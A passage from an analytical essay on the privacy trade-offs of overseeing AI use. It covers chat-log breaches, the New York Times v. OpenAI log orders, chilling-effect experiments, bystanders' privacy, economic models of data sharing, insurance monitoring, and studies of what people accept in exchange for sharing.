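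The table's figures also depend on the later stages not repeating the first stage's mistakes. Every classifier may wrongly flag a novelist's poisoning scene. If each later stage passed on 10% of the innocent conversations it received, people would still read about 1,000 innocent conversations after three stages, and fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

Software still reads all 100 million conversations, however many review stages there are. Extra stages solve most of the problem for people who object only to human readers, but they do almost nothing for people who wanted a choice about being monitored. Human review can also help innocent users, such as a virologist flagged by mistake, who may prefer that a person read her messages and recognize her profession rather than have software suspend her account automatically.

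### Breaches and court orders

Stored conversations can harm people even if no overseer reads them. Tran and colleagues recount that in December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared. These conversations contained passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. Research collections carry the same risk. ShareGPT, an open dataset of ChatGPT conversations, had to close because it contained users' social security numbers.

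AI developers' abuse-monitoring logs hold material similar to what these leaks exposed, though none of the leaks came from such a log. If use is steady, a company that keeps conversations for ninety days could expose three times as many in a single breach as one that keeps them for thirty.

Better security can reduce the risk of a breach, but it does not protect users' data from a court order. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The order applied to users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding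 to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI had promised to remove within 30 days.

OpenAI said that it stored the data separately, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. If privacy means secrecy, users lost little of it while their conversations were stored this way, but if it means control, they lost a good deal, because OpenAI kept conversations they had chosen to delete.

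OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts connected with websites the publishers had named.

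Meanwhile the publishers wanted to read some conversations themselves. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By July 2025 the request was down to 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million without identifying details, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

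Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had failed to explain how the handover would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already restricted what the publishers could do with the data. District Judge Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied both judges: a sample that was tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Stein added that ChatGPT users, unlike the targets of a secret wiretap, had given their data to the company voluntarily. OpenAI complied, with access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material.

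By one measure, the publishers got very little from the 20 million user conversations. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of articles in them, or about one per 830,000 conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). But OpenAI gave that figure in a brief arguing that copying is rare, and the judges had accepted that conversations with no copied text could also be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's fair use defence. The publishers also think they have seen too little. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*) and of choosing obstruction over disclosure (Stanciuc, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*, 2026). In early November they were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (Rijo, *OpenAI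 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A provider that promises to use its safety records only for safety can't guarantee that a court won't order it to preserve or disclose them. The 2025 order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. A promise not to hold the data therefore matters more to a law firm, hospital or bank than a promise not to train on it. Customer-held storage may or may not offer the same protection. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their plans for it, neither said whether someone suing the provider could demand logs from a customer's servers.

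The publishers also have a reasonable argument. They wanted to test a company's claims about how its product behaves, and the company held nearly all the evidence. A regulator or researcher investigating a safety failure would be in the same position, and might also distrust a search that the company designed and ran.

### Reuse and power

Sometimes the company itself finds a new use for the data. Privacy International pointed out in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could search a user's email and calendar, the setting that let the company train models on such data was on by default for ordinary consumers. Someone who connected a calendar to plan a holiday also allowed OpenAI to train on it, unless they found the setting and turned it off.

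A company can also infer facts that nobody gave it. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known story of the American retailer Target, which inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for maternity products before her family knew. Such inferences are a problem for the control account, because people can't sensibly consent to an inference they don't foresee. Wei and colleagues argue that they are also a problem for contextual integrity. The customer believes she is in a shop and judges the flow of information by that setting, while the company is in effect assessing her health.

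Some safety systems make such inferences on purpose. ChatGPT, for example, makes notes on earlier warning signs, which an insurer or employer might want for reasons that wouldn't benefit the user.

Whoever holds the records also gains power over the people in them. In 2019 Kazakhstan became the first country to force its population to install a certificate that could decrypt traffic through the largest internet provider, as Karpa recounts in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026). The certificate mainly targeted social media and communications services, which Karpa says suggests that its purpose was political and had little to do with security. It was active for only about three weeks, but it showed people what the government could do.

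AI companies are not authoritarian governments, and their customers can usually leave. But a few companies now hold intimate records of a very large number of people, and Privacy International worries that governments will find those records tempting. Companies already give some of these records to the police when they judge a user dangerous. The company largely decides what counts as dangerous or as misuse, and a user who disagrees has no access to comparable records about the company.

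### Self-censorship

People who think they are being watched may stop saying or looking up lawful things, which researchers call a *chilling effect*. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) report the strongest test of it in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. They followed 827 people, a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, for six weeks in 2023.

An app showed each participant a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject every few days, 19 times in all. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both mentioned the collection of people's data; otherwise neither did. For example, one article about abortion covered new bans in American states, while the surveillance version covered women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use the data. Participants believed the study was about news consumption. After reading, they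 said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. The researchers also invited them to search for sensitive information about it and paste in a link, and on some subjects asked a personal question that they could decline to answer.

Nearly everyone saw both kinds of article at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. After a surveillance article, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they would search fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer the personal question fell by 23%. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of doing each, the chance would drop to about 47% for searching and 44% for answering.

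These effects are small, and their cause isn't entirely clear. The surveillance articles raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort. So the articles may have lowered comfort mostly by alerting readers to a specific danger, such as the use of health data against women who had abortions. There is also little sign that the effect accumulates. People who happened to see more surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. But that comparison is weak because nearly everyone saw a similar number of these articles.

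The study mostly measured how comfortable people felt, along with two small actions they took within a survey. Older research on the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency measured what people did in ordinary life. Festic and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jon Penney, which found that traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the revelations, and a 2017 study by Marthews and Tucker, which found a drop in sensitive Google searches across 41 countries. Without random assignment, these studies can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can. Penney now argues that surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live", according to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects* (2026), but the experimental evidence doesn't yet establish a claim that broad.

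Promising people confidentiality may not undo the effect of surveillance on what they say. Karpa ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. A reminder that the government might have access to their online activity reduced answers to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. An assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential had no detectable effect. People in a democracy might believe such an assurance more readily, but an AI company shouldn't assume that one will make its users speak freely.

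None of these experiments involved a chatbot under safety monitoring, and there is some evidence that chatbot users are hard to deter. Tran and colleagues' participants doubted on average that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health with it and 35% their finances. Still, ChatGPT has so many users that deterring even 3% of them from asking about a frightening symptom would affect a great many people, including some who needed the answer.

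Overseers also lose if people become guarded when they know about the monitoring, because they will learn less from the records about how the system handles unguarded conversations. A company could get more candid records by keeping quiet about its monitoring, but that would mislead the people who would have objected.

### People who never agreed

Ruth could decide that a useful agent is worth these risks, but her sister made no such decision when she wrote to Ruth about leaving her husband. She may not know that Ruth has an agent, and she can't change its settings, delete its records or choose a different provider. Privacy International asks what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data" when someone uses OpenAI's agent, and Ruth's employer might well object if the agent read confidential work messages in her inbox. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*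 (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) expects personal assistants to use smart glasses and always-on microphones, which also record people nearby who have sent the user nothing.

The usual protections work better for users than for bystanders. A company can remove Ruth's name from the thread but leave in the name of her sister's husband. In Tran and colleagues' survey, consent was one of the few things that made sharing more acceptable, but nobody has asked Ruth's sister for hers. Judge Stein's point that ChatGPT users gave their data voluntarily doesn't apply to the people those users wrote about. Bystanders may also have more at stake. A leak of the email would embarrass Ruth but might put her sister in danger.

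Contextual integrity explains what is new here better than the control account does. On the control account, the sister gave up most of her control when she sent the email, because any recipient might show it to someone else. If Ruth showed it to a close friend to ask for advice, her sister would probably understand, but she would not expect a company to keep a copy for thirty days in case one of its reviewers needed to read it.

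Oversight can also protect bystanders, such as the people the Chinese studio deceived on dating apps. Ruth's mother would have been left with an uninsured flat if overseers had been banned from reading anything that came from a third party. A narrower rule might let an overseer read the two insurance policies and the agent's letter but not the rest of the thread. Even then, a person or program would have to read enough of the sister's email to know that it wasn't about insurance.

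## Why individual choices produce the wrong amount of access

Ruth's choice about whether to let an overseer see what her agent does also affects other people. If her records lead the developer to find and fix a fault in how its agents handle insurance, everyone who uses those agents will benefit. If a stranger reads her inbox, they will learn about her sister's marriage. Ruth has little reason to fully consider either effect, so users who choose as she does may share too little or too much.

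### A model of one user's choice

Suppose we could measure every effect of sharing in the same unit, such as dollars. A user shares when

own benefit + payment ≥ privacy cost

Sharing is good for everyone together when

own benefit + benefit to others − harm to others ≥ privacy cost

The payment is missing from the second condition because it only moves money from one person to another.

Suppose sharing would benefit Ruth by 1, since the developer might fix a fault that would have hurt her, but she would lose 10 in privacy. It would benefit other people by 30 and harm people like her sister by 5. Sharing is worthwhile because 1 + 30 − 5 = 26, which is more than Ruth's loss of 10. But Ruth compares only her own benefit of 1 with that loss, so she refuses. A payment of 9 would raise her benefit to 10, just enough for her to agree.

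Now suppose the sister's husband is violent and the emails mention where she plans to go, which raises the harm to others to 35. Since 1 + 30 − 35 = −4, sharing would be a mistake even if Ruth's own privacy were worth nothing. But her own benefit and loss of privacy are the same as before, so she would still share for a payment of 9.

| Effect of paying Ruth 9 to share | Harm to others is 5 | Harm to others is 35 |
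|---|---|---|
| Ruth (1 + 9 − 10) | 0 | 0 |
| People who benefit from the oversight and pay for it (30 − 9) | +21 | +21 |
| People harmed | −5 | −35 |
| Everyone together | +16 | −14 |

If the harm to others exceeds 21, the payment buys sharing that leaves people worse off overall. Ruth may care about her sister, and if so she will count some of the harm as her own and want a payment of more than 9. She is less likely to do that for a stranger whose details are in the same inbox.

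Adding up gains and losses also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Someone who thinks of privacy as control could object that the gain of 30 goes to strangers, while the sister never agreed to lose 5. So a positive total doesn't settle whether an overseer may read her email.

### Oversight as a public good

Economists call something a *public good* if people can enjoy it without paying and one person's enjoyment doesn't leave less for others. Street lighting is a standard example. The knowledge a developer gains from oversight is another, because when the developer uses it to fix an agent, users who refused to share their records also get the fix.

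Suppose 31 people use the agent and each person's shared records benefit every user by 1. As in the numbers above, sharing then brings 1 to the person who shares and a total of 30 to the others. If everyone shares, each user gains 31 and loses 10 in privacy, for a net gain of 21. But whatever the others do, a user who refuses avoids the privacy loss of 10 and gives up a benefit of only 1. If everyone reasons this way, nobody shares and nobody benefits.

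In January 2026, individual users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could either let the company keep their transcripts for five years, for model development and safety improvements, or keep their data out of training and have it held for 30 days. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a 2026 blog post, advises almost everyone to opt out, even though its author loves coding agents, wants them to succeed and expects the companies to act in good faith. An agent might come across a medical record in the wrong folder, and the user would have no way to delete that one transcript. The advice is sensible for each reader, but if everyone followed it, Anthropic would lose the five-year records that it uses partly for safety. A delete button would solve part of this problem by making it less risky to opt in.

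A payment can solve the problem only if somebody is willing to make it. The benefit of 30 is spread so thinly over many people that none of them would offer Ruth 9 on their own. The developer could pay on their behalf, but it would probably consider only what it expects to earn from a safer product. If it expects to earn 6, it won't offer her 9.

Computer security has a similar problem. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that openness about how a system works can benefit everyone who relies on it, even where customers show little demand for it. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws, which is buying a public good. But a company that is open about its systems gives up its own secrecy, while oversight of AI use requires users to give up some of their privacy, so a good argument for openness doesn't automatically justify oversight.

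The shortage will also be worse for rare failures and for failures in fields like medicine and law. A modest number of volunteers may be enough to find a common mistake, and a developer learns very little more about it from the millionth transcript. Developers need many more records to find rare failures. They also need many more from medicine and law, where organisations' duties of confidentiality to patients and clients make sharing especially difficult.

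### When one person's data reveal another's

Data externalities can also lead people to share too much. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen with one platform (a company that collects data) and two users.

The platform wants to estimate a fact about each of two users, such as her tastes. The two facts are normally distributed and correlated, so learning one helps the platform estimate the other. The information leaked about a user is the reduction in the platform's mean squared error when it estimates her fact. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and costs the first user ½ and the second user *v*. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

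Suppose the correlation is close to 1. The first user will sell, because her data are worth more to the platform than her privacy is to her. The platform can then use her data to work out almost everything about the second user. The second user has almost nothing left to protect, so she will accept a price near zero, even if she would once have paid a lot to keep her secret. But the second user's data also reveal the first user, so the first user can't charge much either, and the platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing.

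If *v* is 1 or less, this outcome is efficient, because the platform gains at least as much as each user loses, although it keeps nearly all of the gain for itself. If the platform learns everything about both users, counted as one unit each, the total gain is

(1 − ½) + (1 − *v*) = 1.5 − *v*

At *v* = 10, the platform and the two users are together 8.5 worse off than if nobody had sold, and the loss grows without limit as *v* rises.

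The same thing can happen when both users value their privacy more than the platform values their data. Acemoglu and colleagues also give formulas for two similar users whose data are noisy. If the correlation is 0.9 and each user values her privacy at 2 per unit, a user who expected the other to refuse would want a payment of 1. If she expects the other to sell, she will accept 0.44, because refusing would protect little. The platform can therefore buy both sets of data for 0.44 each, while each user loses privacy worth 1.25 to her. Someone who sees the low price might wrongly conclude that the users don't care about privacy.

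This result assumes that when more than one outcome is stable, users settle on the one that is best for the platform. At a price of 0.44, neither user would sell if she expected the other to refuse, so both refusing is also stable, and it would leave both better off. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests something similar, in which users pool their transcripts and bargain together. A pool might get its members a better price, but it would have no particular reason to protect people outside it.

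Ruth's sister is one of those people. In the model, everyone whose information leaks is a user the platform can make an offer to, but nobody has offered the sister anything. If she used the same provider, the model would fit her email thread with Ruth very well, because both inboxes contain the same words. Once Ruth had shared her copy, the sister would protect little by withholding hers.

Other economists, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, have argued that markets produce too little data sharing, because data lead to better products and more innovation. *Too Much Data* allows for these benefits, and its ideal outcome usually involves a lot of sharing. But it finds that closing the market would help if the people who value privacy highly lose more from other people's disclosures than everyone else could gain. In one example with two communities of ten people, fairly weak correlations between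 the communities are enough to make closing the market beneficial. Competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix the problem.

The paper's total includes the gains and losses of the platform and its users, but no separate benefit to strangers from safer AI. Including that benefit would reverse the conclusion if it were large enough. So the theory alone can't show whether people will share too much or too little with an overseer, and the answer probably differs by type of record. A log of which tools Ruth's agent used could help a developer find faults and would reveal little about her sister, so users will probably share too few such logs. A full copy of her inbox would reveal a lot about other people, so paying for it could easily do more harm than good.

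### Who volunteers

Even if a payment attracted the right number of people, it might not attract the misusers the overseer needs to find. Suppose that ten of a million users are misusers, and that 60% of the honest users agree to let an overseer watch their accounts but none of the misusers do. The overseer sees about 600,000 accounts, none of which belongs to a misuser. If its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, it will flag about 600 of them. A larger payment would bring in more honest users and more false alarms, but a misuser who could lose an account or go to prison is unlikely to accept any reasonable sum.

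Real misusers are not always careful to avoid monitoring. The developers who hid scientists' biological research behind a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service also discussed their business in accounts that Anthropic could read. A thief who steals a login also cannot control whether its owner agreed to monitoring. If 60% of business customers volunteered, an overseer could look for stolen credentials in their traffic, which would give those businesses their own reason to agree.

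Volunteers are much more useful for finding model failures, and 600,000 of them would give a developer plenty of evidence about the kinds of task they do. But if people with sensitive correspondence don't volunteer, the results can be very inaccurate.

Suppose that 20% of users give their agents sensitive correspondence, which the agents mishandle 1% of the time, and that the agents fail at other users' tasks 0.1% of the time. If everyone uses their agent equally often, the true failure rate is 0.28%. Now suppose that only 10% of the people with sensitive correspondence share their records, but enough other users do that 60% of all users are sharing. The failure rate in the shared records will be 0.13%, less than half the true figure.

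The developer can correct this if it knows how many users have delicate correspondence. Among a million users, 20,000 of the volunteers would have such correspondence, and the developer could give their records extra weight. The correction won't work if nobody with delicate correspondence volunteers. It will also mislead the developer if those who volunteer have milder secrets than those who refuse, and the developer may have no way to check whether they do.

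### Drivers who let an insurer watch them

Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a similar bargain in *Buying Data from Consumers*, which covers more than a million customers of a large American car insurer between 2012 and 2016. The insurer offered new customers a device that plugged into the car and tracked mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers who accepted got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%. The insurer later adjusted their premiums according to how they had driven, and those who finished the monitoring got a further discount averaging about 7%.

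Only 10–20% of drivers completed the monitoring. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period when the insurer told them what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty.

Drivers made about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterwards. To rule out general trends, Jin and Vasserman compared this change with the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. They found that the change in behaviour explained 64% of the difference in risk between the two groups. The rest came from selection, because safer drivers were more likely to join. After monitoring ended, drivers who had completed the programme still made 22% fewer claims than the others.

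But many bad drivers also joined. The worst-scoring fifth of monitored drivers later made 40% more claims than drivers who had not taken part. Bad drivers may not know that they are bad, and this insurer rarely raised premiums because of a poor score. People who misuse AI usually know what they are doing and have more to lose, so they would probably opt out of a voluntary programme more often than bad drivers did.

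Jin and Vasserman estimate from drivers' choices that the average driver was willing to give up $93 to avoid being monitored. That figure includes the hassle and the effort of driving carefully as well as any loss of privacy, and their data can't separate these. The programme still seems to have been worthwhile. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, puts the gain at about $13 per driver per year after subtracting rival insurers' losses.

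In a simulation from the same study, a rule that made the insurer share its monitoring data with rivals reduced its incentive to collect the data. Fewer drivers took part, and consumers ended up worse off. An AI developer might likewise pay users less for records if its competitors would benefit, even though the competitors' customers might gain a lot from what it learned.

Car insurance differs from AI oversight in several ways. An insurer learns about accidents whether or not the driver agreed to monitoring, which is how Jin and Vasserman could tell that volunteers were safer. If someone who refuses monitoring misuses an AI system, the overseer may never find out, so it can't measure in the same way how people who opt in differ from those who refuse.

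A change in behaviour under monitoring also means something different in AI oversight than in car insurance. The insurer wants safer driving, but someone who behaves well on a monitored AI account may be doing harm on another. Changed behaviour also makes model failures harder to find, because guarded users leave less informative records. Finally, a device that records Ruth's braking reveals far less about her sister than Ruth's inbox does.

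The study also cannot show what would happen if most people took part. Jin and Vasserman decline to extend their results to much higher participation, partly because the drivers who refused to take part may be less able to change how they drive.

### When refusal looks like guilt

Voluntary monitoring may not stay voluntary. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, warned that once people with good records start disclosing them, everyone else may have to disclose theirs too, a process economists call *unravelling*.

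A buyer knows that a crate of oranges holds at most 100. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges after delivery. A seller with 100 will say so, to get the full price. The buyer can then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will speak up too. The same reasoning applies to 98 and each lower number, until the buyer concludes that a silent seller's crate is nearly empty.

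Peppet feared that personal information would go the same way. He describes a company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Only convicted criminals had to enrol at first, but the company expected everyone else to volunteer because, one of its executives said, opting out "puts more of a flag on you". One of Peppet's students had felt similar pressure when another woman told employers in interviews that she didn't plan to have children in the next five years. Other women then had to say the same or leave employers to guess. This is a data externality too, because one woman's disclosure changed what employers would infer from another's silence.

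With AI, honest users might share their records to show that they have nothing to hide. How suspicious a refusal should look depends on how many honest people still refuse. In the example above, with 60% of honest users sharing, about 400,000 people refuse and ten of them are misusers, or 1 in 40,000. If 99% of honest users shared, about 1 in 1,000 refusers would be a misuser, and if 99.99% did, about 1 in 11. So refusal is very weak evidence of misuse until almost everyone shares. An employer or overseer who hasn't calculated this might become suspicious much sooner.

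Peppet gives several reasons why unravelling can fail. If disclosure is costly, even people with good records may keep quiet. Silence is also hard to interpret if the seller may not know how many oranges are in the crate. Ruth may likewise not know about her agent's mistakes, such as misreading an insurance policy.

The other side also has to notice the silence and judge how bad the hidden information could be. Before American law required nutrition labels, only makers of lower-fat salad dressings disclosed the fat content. Shoppers had no clear idea how fatty an unlabelled dressing could be, so they couldn't tell very fatty dressings from moderately fatty ones. Social norms can also make people more likely to stay silent. At colleges that made SAT scores optional, women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores, perhaps because they shared a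 view that the test was unfair.

Peppet thought these obstacles would do little to protect privacy as monitoring became cheaper. But the insurance market had not unravelled by 2016. Jin and Vasserman attribute this partly to drivers' dislike of monitoring and partly to competition, because an insurer that charged unmonitored drivers more would have lost them to its rivals. State regulators' hostility to price increases also discouraged the insurer from charging these drivers more.

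Unravelling is also harder with AI because the buyer of oranges can count the whole crate, while an overseer sees only the accounts a user chooses to show it. Someone misusing AI could share one clean account and do the damage from another, or from another provider's system. A clean record therefore proves little, and honest users have less to gain by offering one. A hospital or law firm can also easily explain a refusal, because it has other people's secrets to keep, but a small software supplier might find it harder to refuse a large customer that asked for logs from the supplier's agents.

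If refusal did become suspect, users would bear more of the burden of oversight. In the model of Ruth's choice, a payment of 9 makes her willing to share and leaves her no worse off than before. A penalty of 9 for refusing, such as a higher price or a lost contract, also makes her willing to share, but only because sharing and refusing both leave her 9 worse off. The overseer gets the same records either way, but under the penalty her agreement doesn't show that she finds the bargain acceptable.

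Peppet considers three kinds of legal protection. A rule against asking for information doesn't stop people with good records from volunteering it. A rule against disclosing it would restrict what people may say about themselves, and they might find other ways to signal the same thing. He thinks a rule against using the information works best, though it is hard to enact because people with good records want to be rewarded for them. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, for example, bars American health insurers from using genetic information against customers, so they can't penalise someone for keeping a test result private. A similar rule for AI could forbid overseers to treat a refusal to share as evidence of misuse. Overseers would lose little by obeying it as long as many honest people still refuse.

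## What people accept in exchange for sharing

In the model of Ruth's choice, a payment of 9 was just enough because she valued her privacy at exactly 10. Real people's valuations are much less stable. Many people will refuse to share some information about themselves for $2, but few will give up $2 to protect the same information. So an overseer that wants to know what access would cost can get very different answers depending on how it asks.

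### What privacy is worth

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports an experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Shoppers earned a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending. One card held $10 and was anonymous, while the other held $12 but let the researchers link the shopper's name to what she bought with it. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other. Others chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card was described first.

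| What the shopper could do | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Keep the anonymous card or swap it | 52% |
| Choose freely, reading about the anonymous card first | 42% |
| Choose freely, reading about the tracked card first | 27% |
| Keep the tracked card or swap it | 10% |

Shoppers were five times as likely to end up with the anonymous card if they started with it. Their starting point shouldn't have mattered, since all four groups faced the same two outcomes. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference, because 96% of a control group took the anonymous card when it held $12 and the tracked one held $10. The effect of the order is less certain, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

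Economists call the least someone would take to give something up her *willingness to accept*, and the most she would spend to get it her *willingness to pay*. The usual explanation for a gap between the two is that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. A shopper who starts with the anonymous card would lose privacy by switching, while one who starts with the tracked card would lose $2. Acquisti and colleagues also mention marketing professor Shane Frederick's suggestion that people ask a high price to show that their dignity isn't for sale, and offer a low one because they resent having to buy privacy at all. If he is right, neither price measures how much the information matters to them.

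The gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to keep it seems to be larger for privacy than for ordinary goods. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people wanted 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to prevent it. In a related survey, most people in one group wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on their behaviour, and most in another wouldn't accept a dollar to allow it.

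Privacy therefore has no single price. The relevant figure depends on who is entitled to the information, and an experiment can't settle that. If Ruth has the right to withhold her inbox, an overseer is asking her to give something up, and the higher figure is fairer. If the monitoring is already running when she first opens her settings, she may not spend much effort or money to stop it, but that would be weak evidence that she doesn't mind. Acquisti and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and so give more of it away.

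Small rewards can also persuade people to share information about others. In 2014, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could sign up to receive $100 in Bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first described in 2017, on the 3,108 students who took part. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

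The students also had to choose a digital wallet for their Bitcoin, and the wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the public and the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and that order affected which one students chose, often in conflict with their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up private data.

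A student's email address isn't very private, so this doesn't show that the students would have traded their friends' letters for a pizza. But it is a small data externality, because the student who got the pizza gave up a friend's privacy. An overseer that offered Ruth a reward for her inbox would be making a similar offer, but her sister would have much more to lose.

### Prices for AI conversations

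More recent studies cover chatbots directly. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, which varied in price, human review of conversations, training on conversations, and sponsored content in answers. Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

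People choosing between imaginary plans may offer to pay more than real customers would, and only 18% of these users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The figures also measure what people would pay to avoid human review, while an overseer needs to know what they would accept to allow it. If the ratio of 5.47 applied here too, users would want about $61 a month to let a company's staff read their chats. Nothing shows that it does apply, but if it did, paying volunteers would cost more than five times what the $11 figure suggests.

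The ranking is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since the artificial setting should affect all three features similarly. Users cared nearly four times as much about human readers as about training, which suggests they would accept automated review more readily than human review. But Zou didn't ask about automated safety checks, and users might feel differently about software that can report them than about software that learns from them.

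Tran and colleagues asked their 300 ChatGPT users what data they would give a chatbot in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 50 as neutral, willingness averaged 61 for chat history, 37 for search history, 27 for the data on their devices and 25 for email. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to oversee personal agents like Ruth's, because people were least willing to trade their email.

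However, answers varied widely, so a sizeable minority might agree even though the average was 25. People may also be more willing to share data when an agent does something useful with it. Ruth connected her inbox to get her bills checked, and she might not have done it for a better chatbot. Someone like her still has to decide whether an overseer may see what the agent already sees.

### Free use and free credits

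Companies and researchers designed most existing bargains to get data for training or research. Of the six in this table, only the last two have safety as their main purpose.

| What the user gets | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of a chatbot | WildChat | Research |
| Free credits | OpenAI's API data-sharing programme | Training and evaluating models |
| No reward, but sharing is the default | Anthropic's consumer plans | Training, including safety improvements |
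| The satisfaction of helping | Donated chat histories | Research and policy |
| Warnings of theft or mistakes | Account-security monitoring | Safety |
| Protection from punishment | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Safety |

From April 2023, researchers built the WildChat dataset by running a public website where anyone could use OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, without paying or opening an account. Visitors first had to agree that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. OpenAI was then charging $20 a month for GPT-4 in ChatGPT, so free access had some value. The researchers collected a million conversations from more than 200,000 internet addresses.

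The website was hosted by Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers, so its visitors were probably more technical than most chatbot users. It also seems to have appealed to people who wanted to stay anonymous. About a tenth of users' messages were rated toxic by at least one of two automated filters. This could help detect misuse, because people who would never volunteer under their own names may accept an offer that doesn't ask for them. But an overseer that found a dangerous user this way would have little more than a scrambled internet address to act on.

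Publishing the logs made this exchange riskier for users than it needs to be for oversight. Tran and colleagues cite research that found users had disclosed health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers in public chat collections such as WildChat. An overseer could keep the logs confidential, but it would have to offer more than free chatbot use, because anyone can now use a good chatbot for free. A free personal agent might work, but it would appeal most to people who can't afford one, and their tasks may differ from other people's.

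OpenAI makes a similar offer to businesses that build on its API. At its launch in December 2024, the programme gave participants up to 11 million free tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text. OpenAI planned to end the offer after about two months but extended it, and it was still running in September 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets out the terms. Eligible organisations get 1 million free tokens a day on one group of models and 10 million on a group of mostly smaller models, or a quarter of those amounts if they are in the two lowest usage tiers. Sharing is off by default, and only an owner of the organisation's account can turn it on. OpenAI uses the data to identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models, and inform their evaluation and training.

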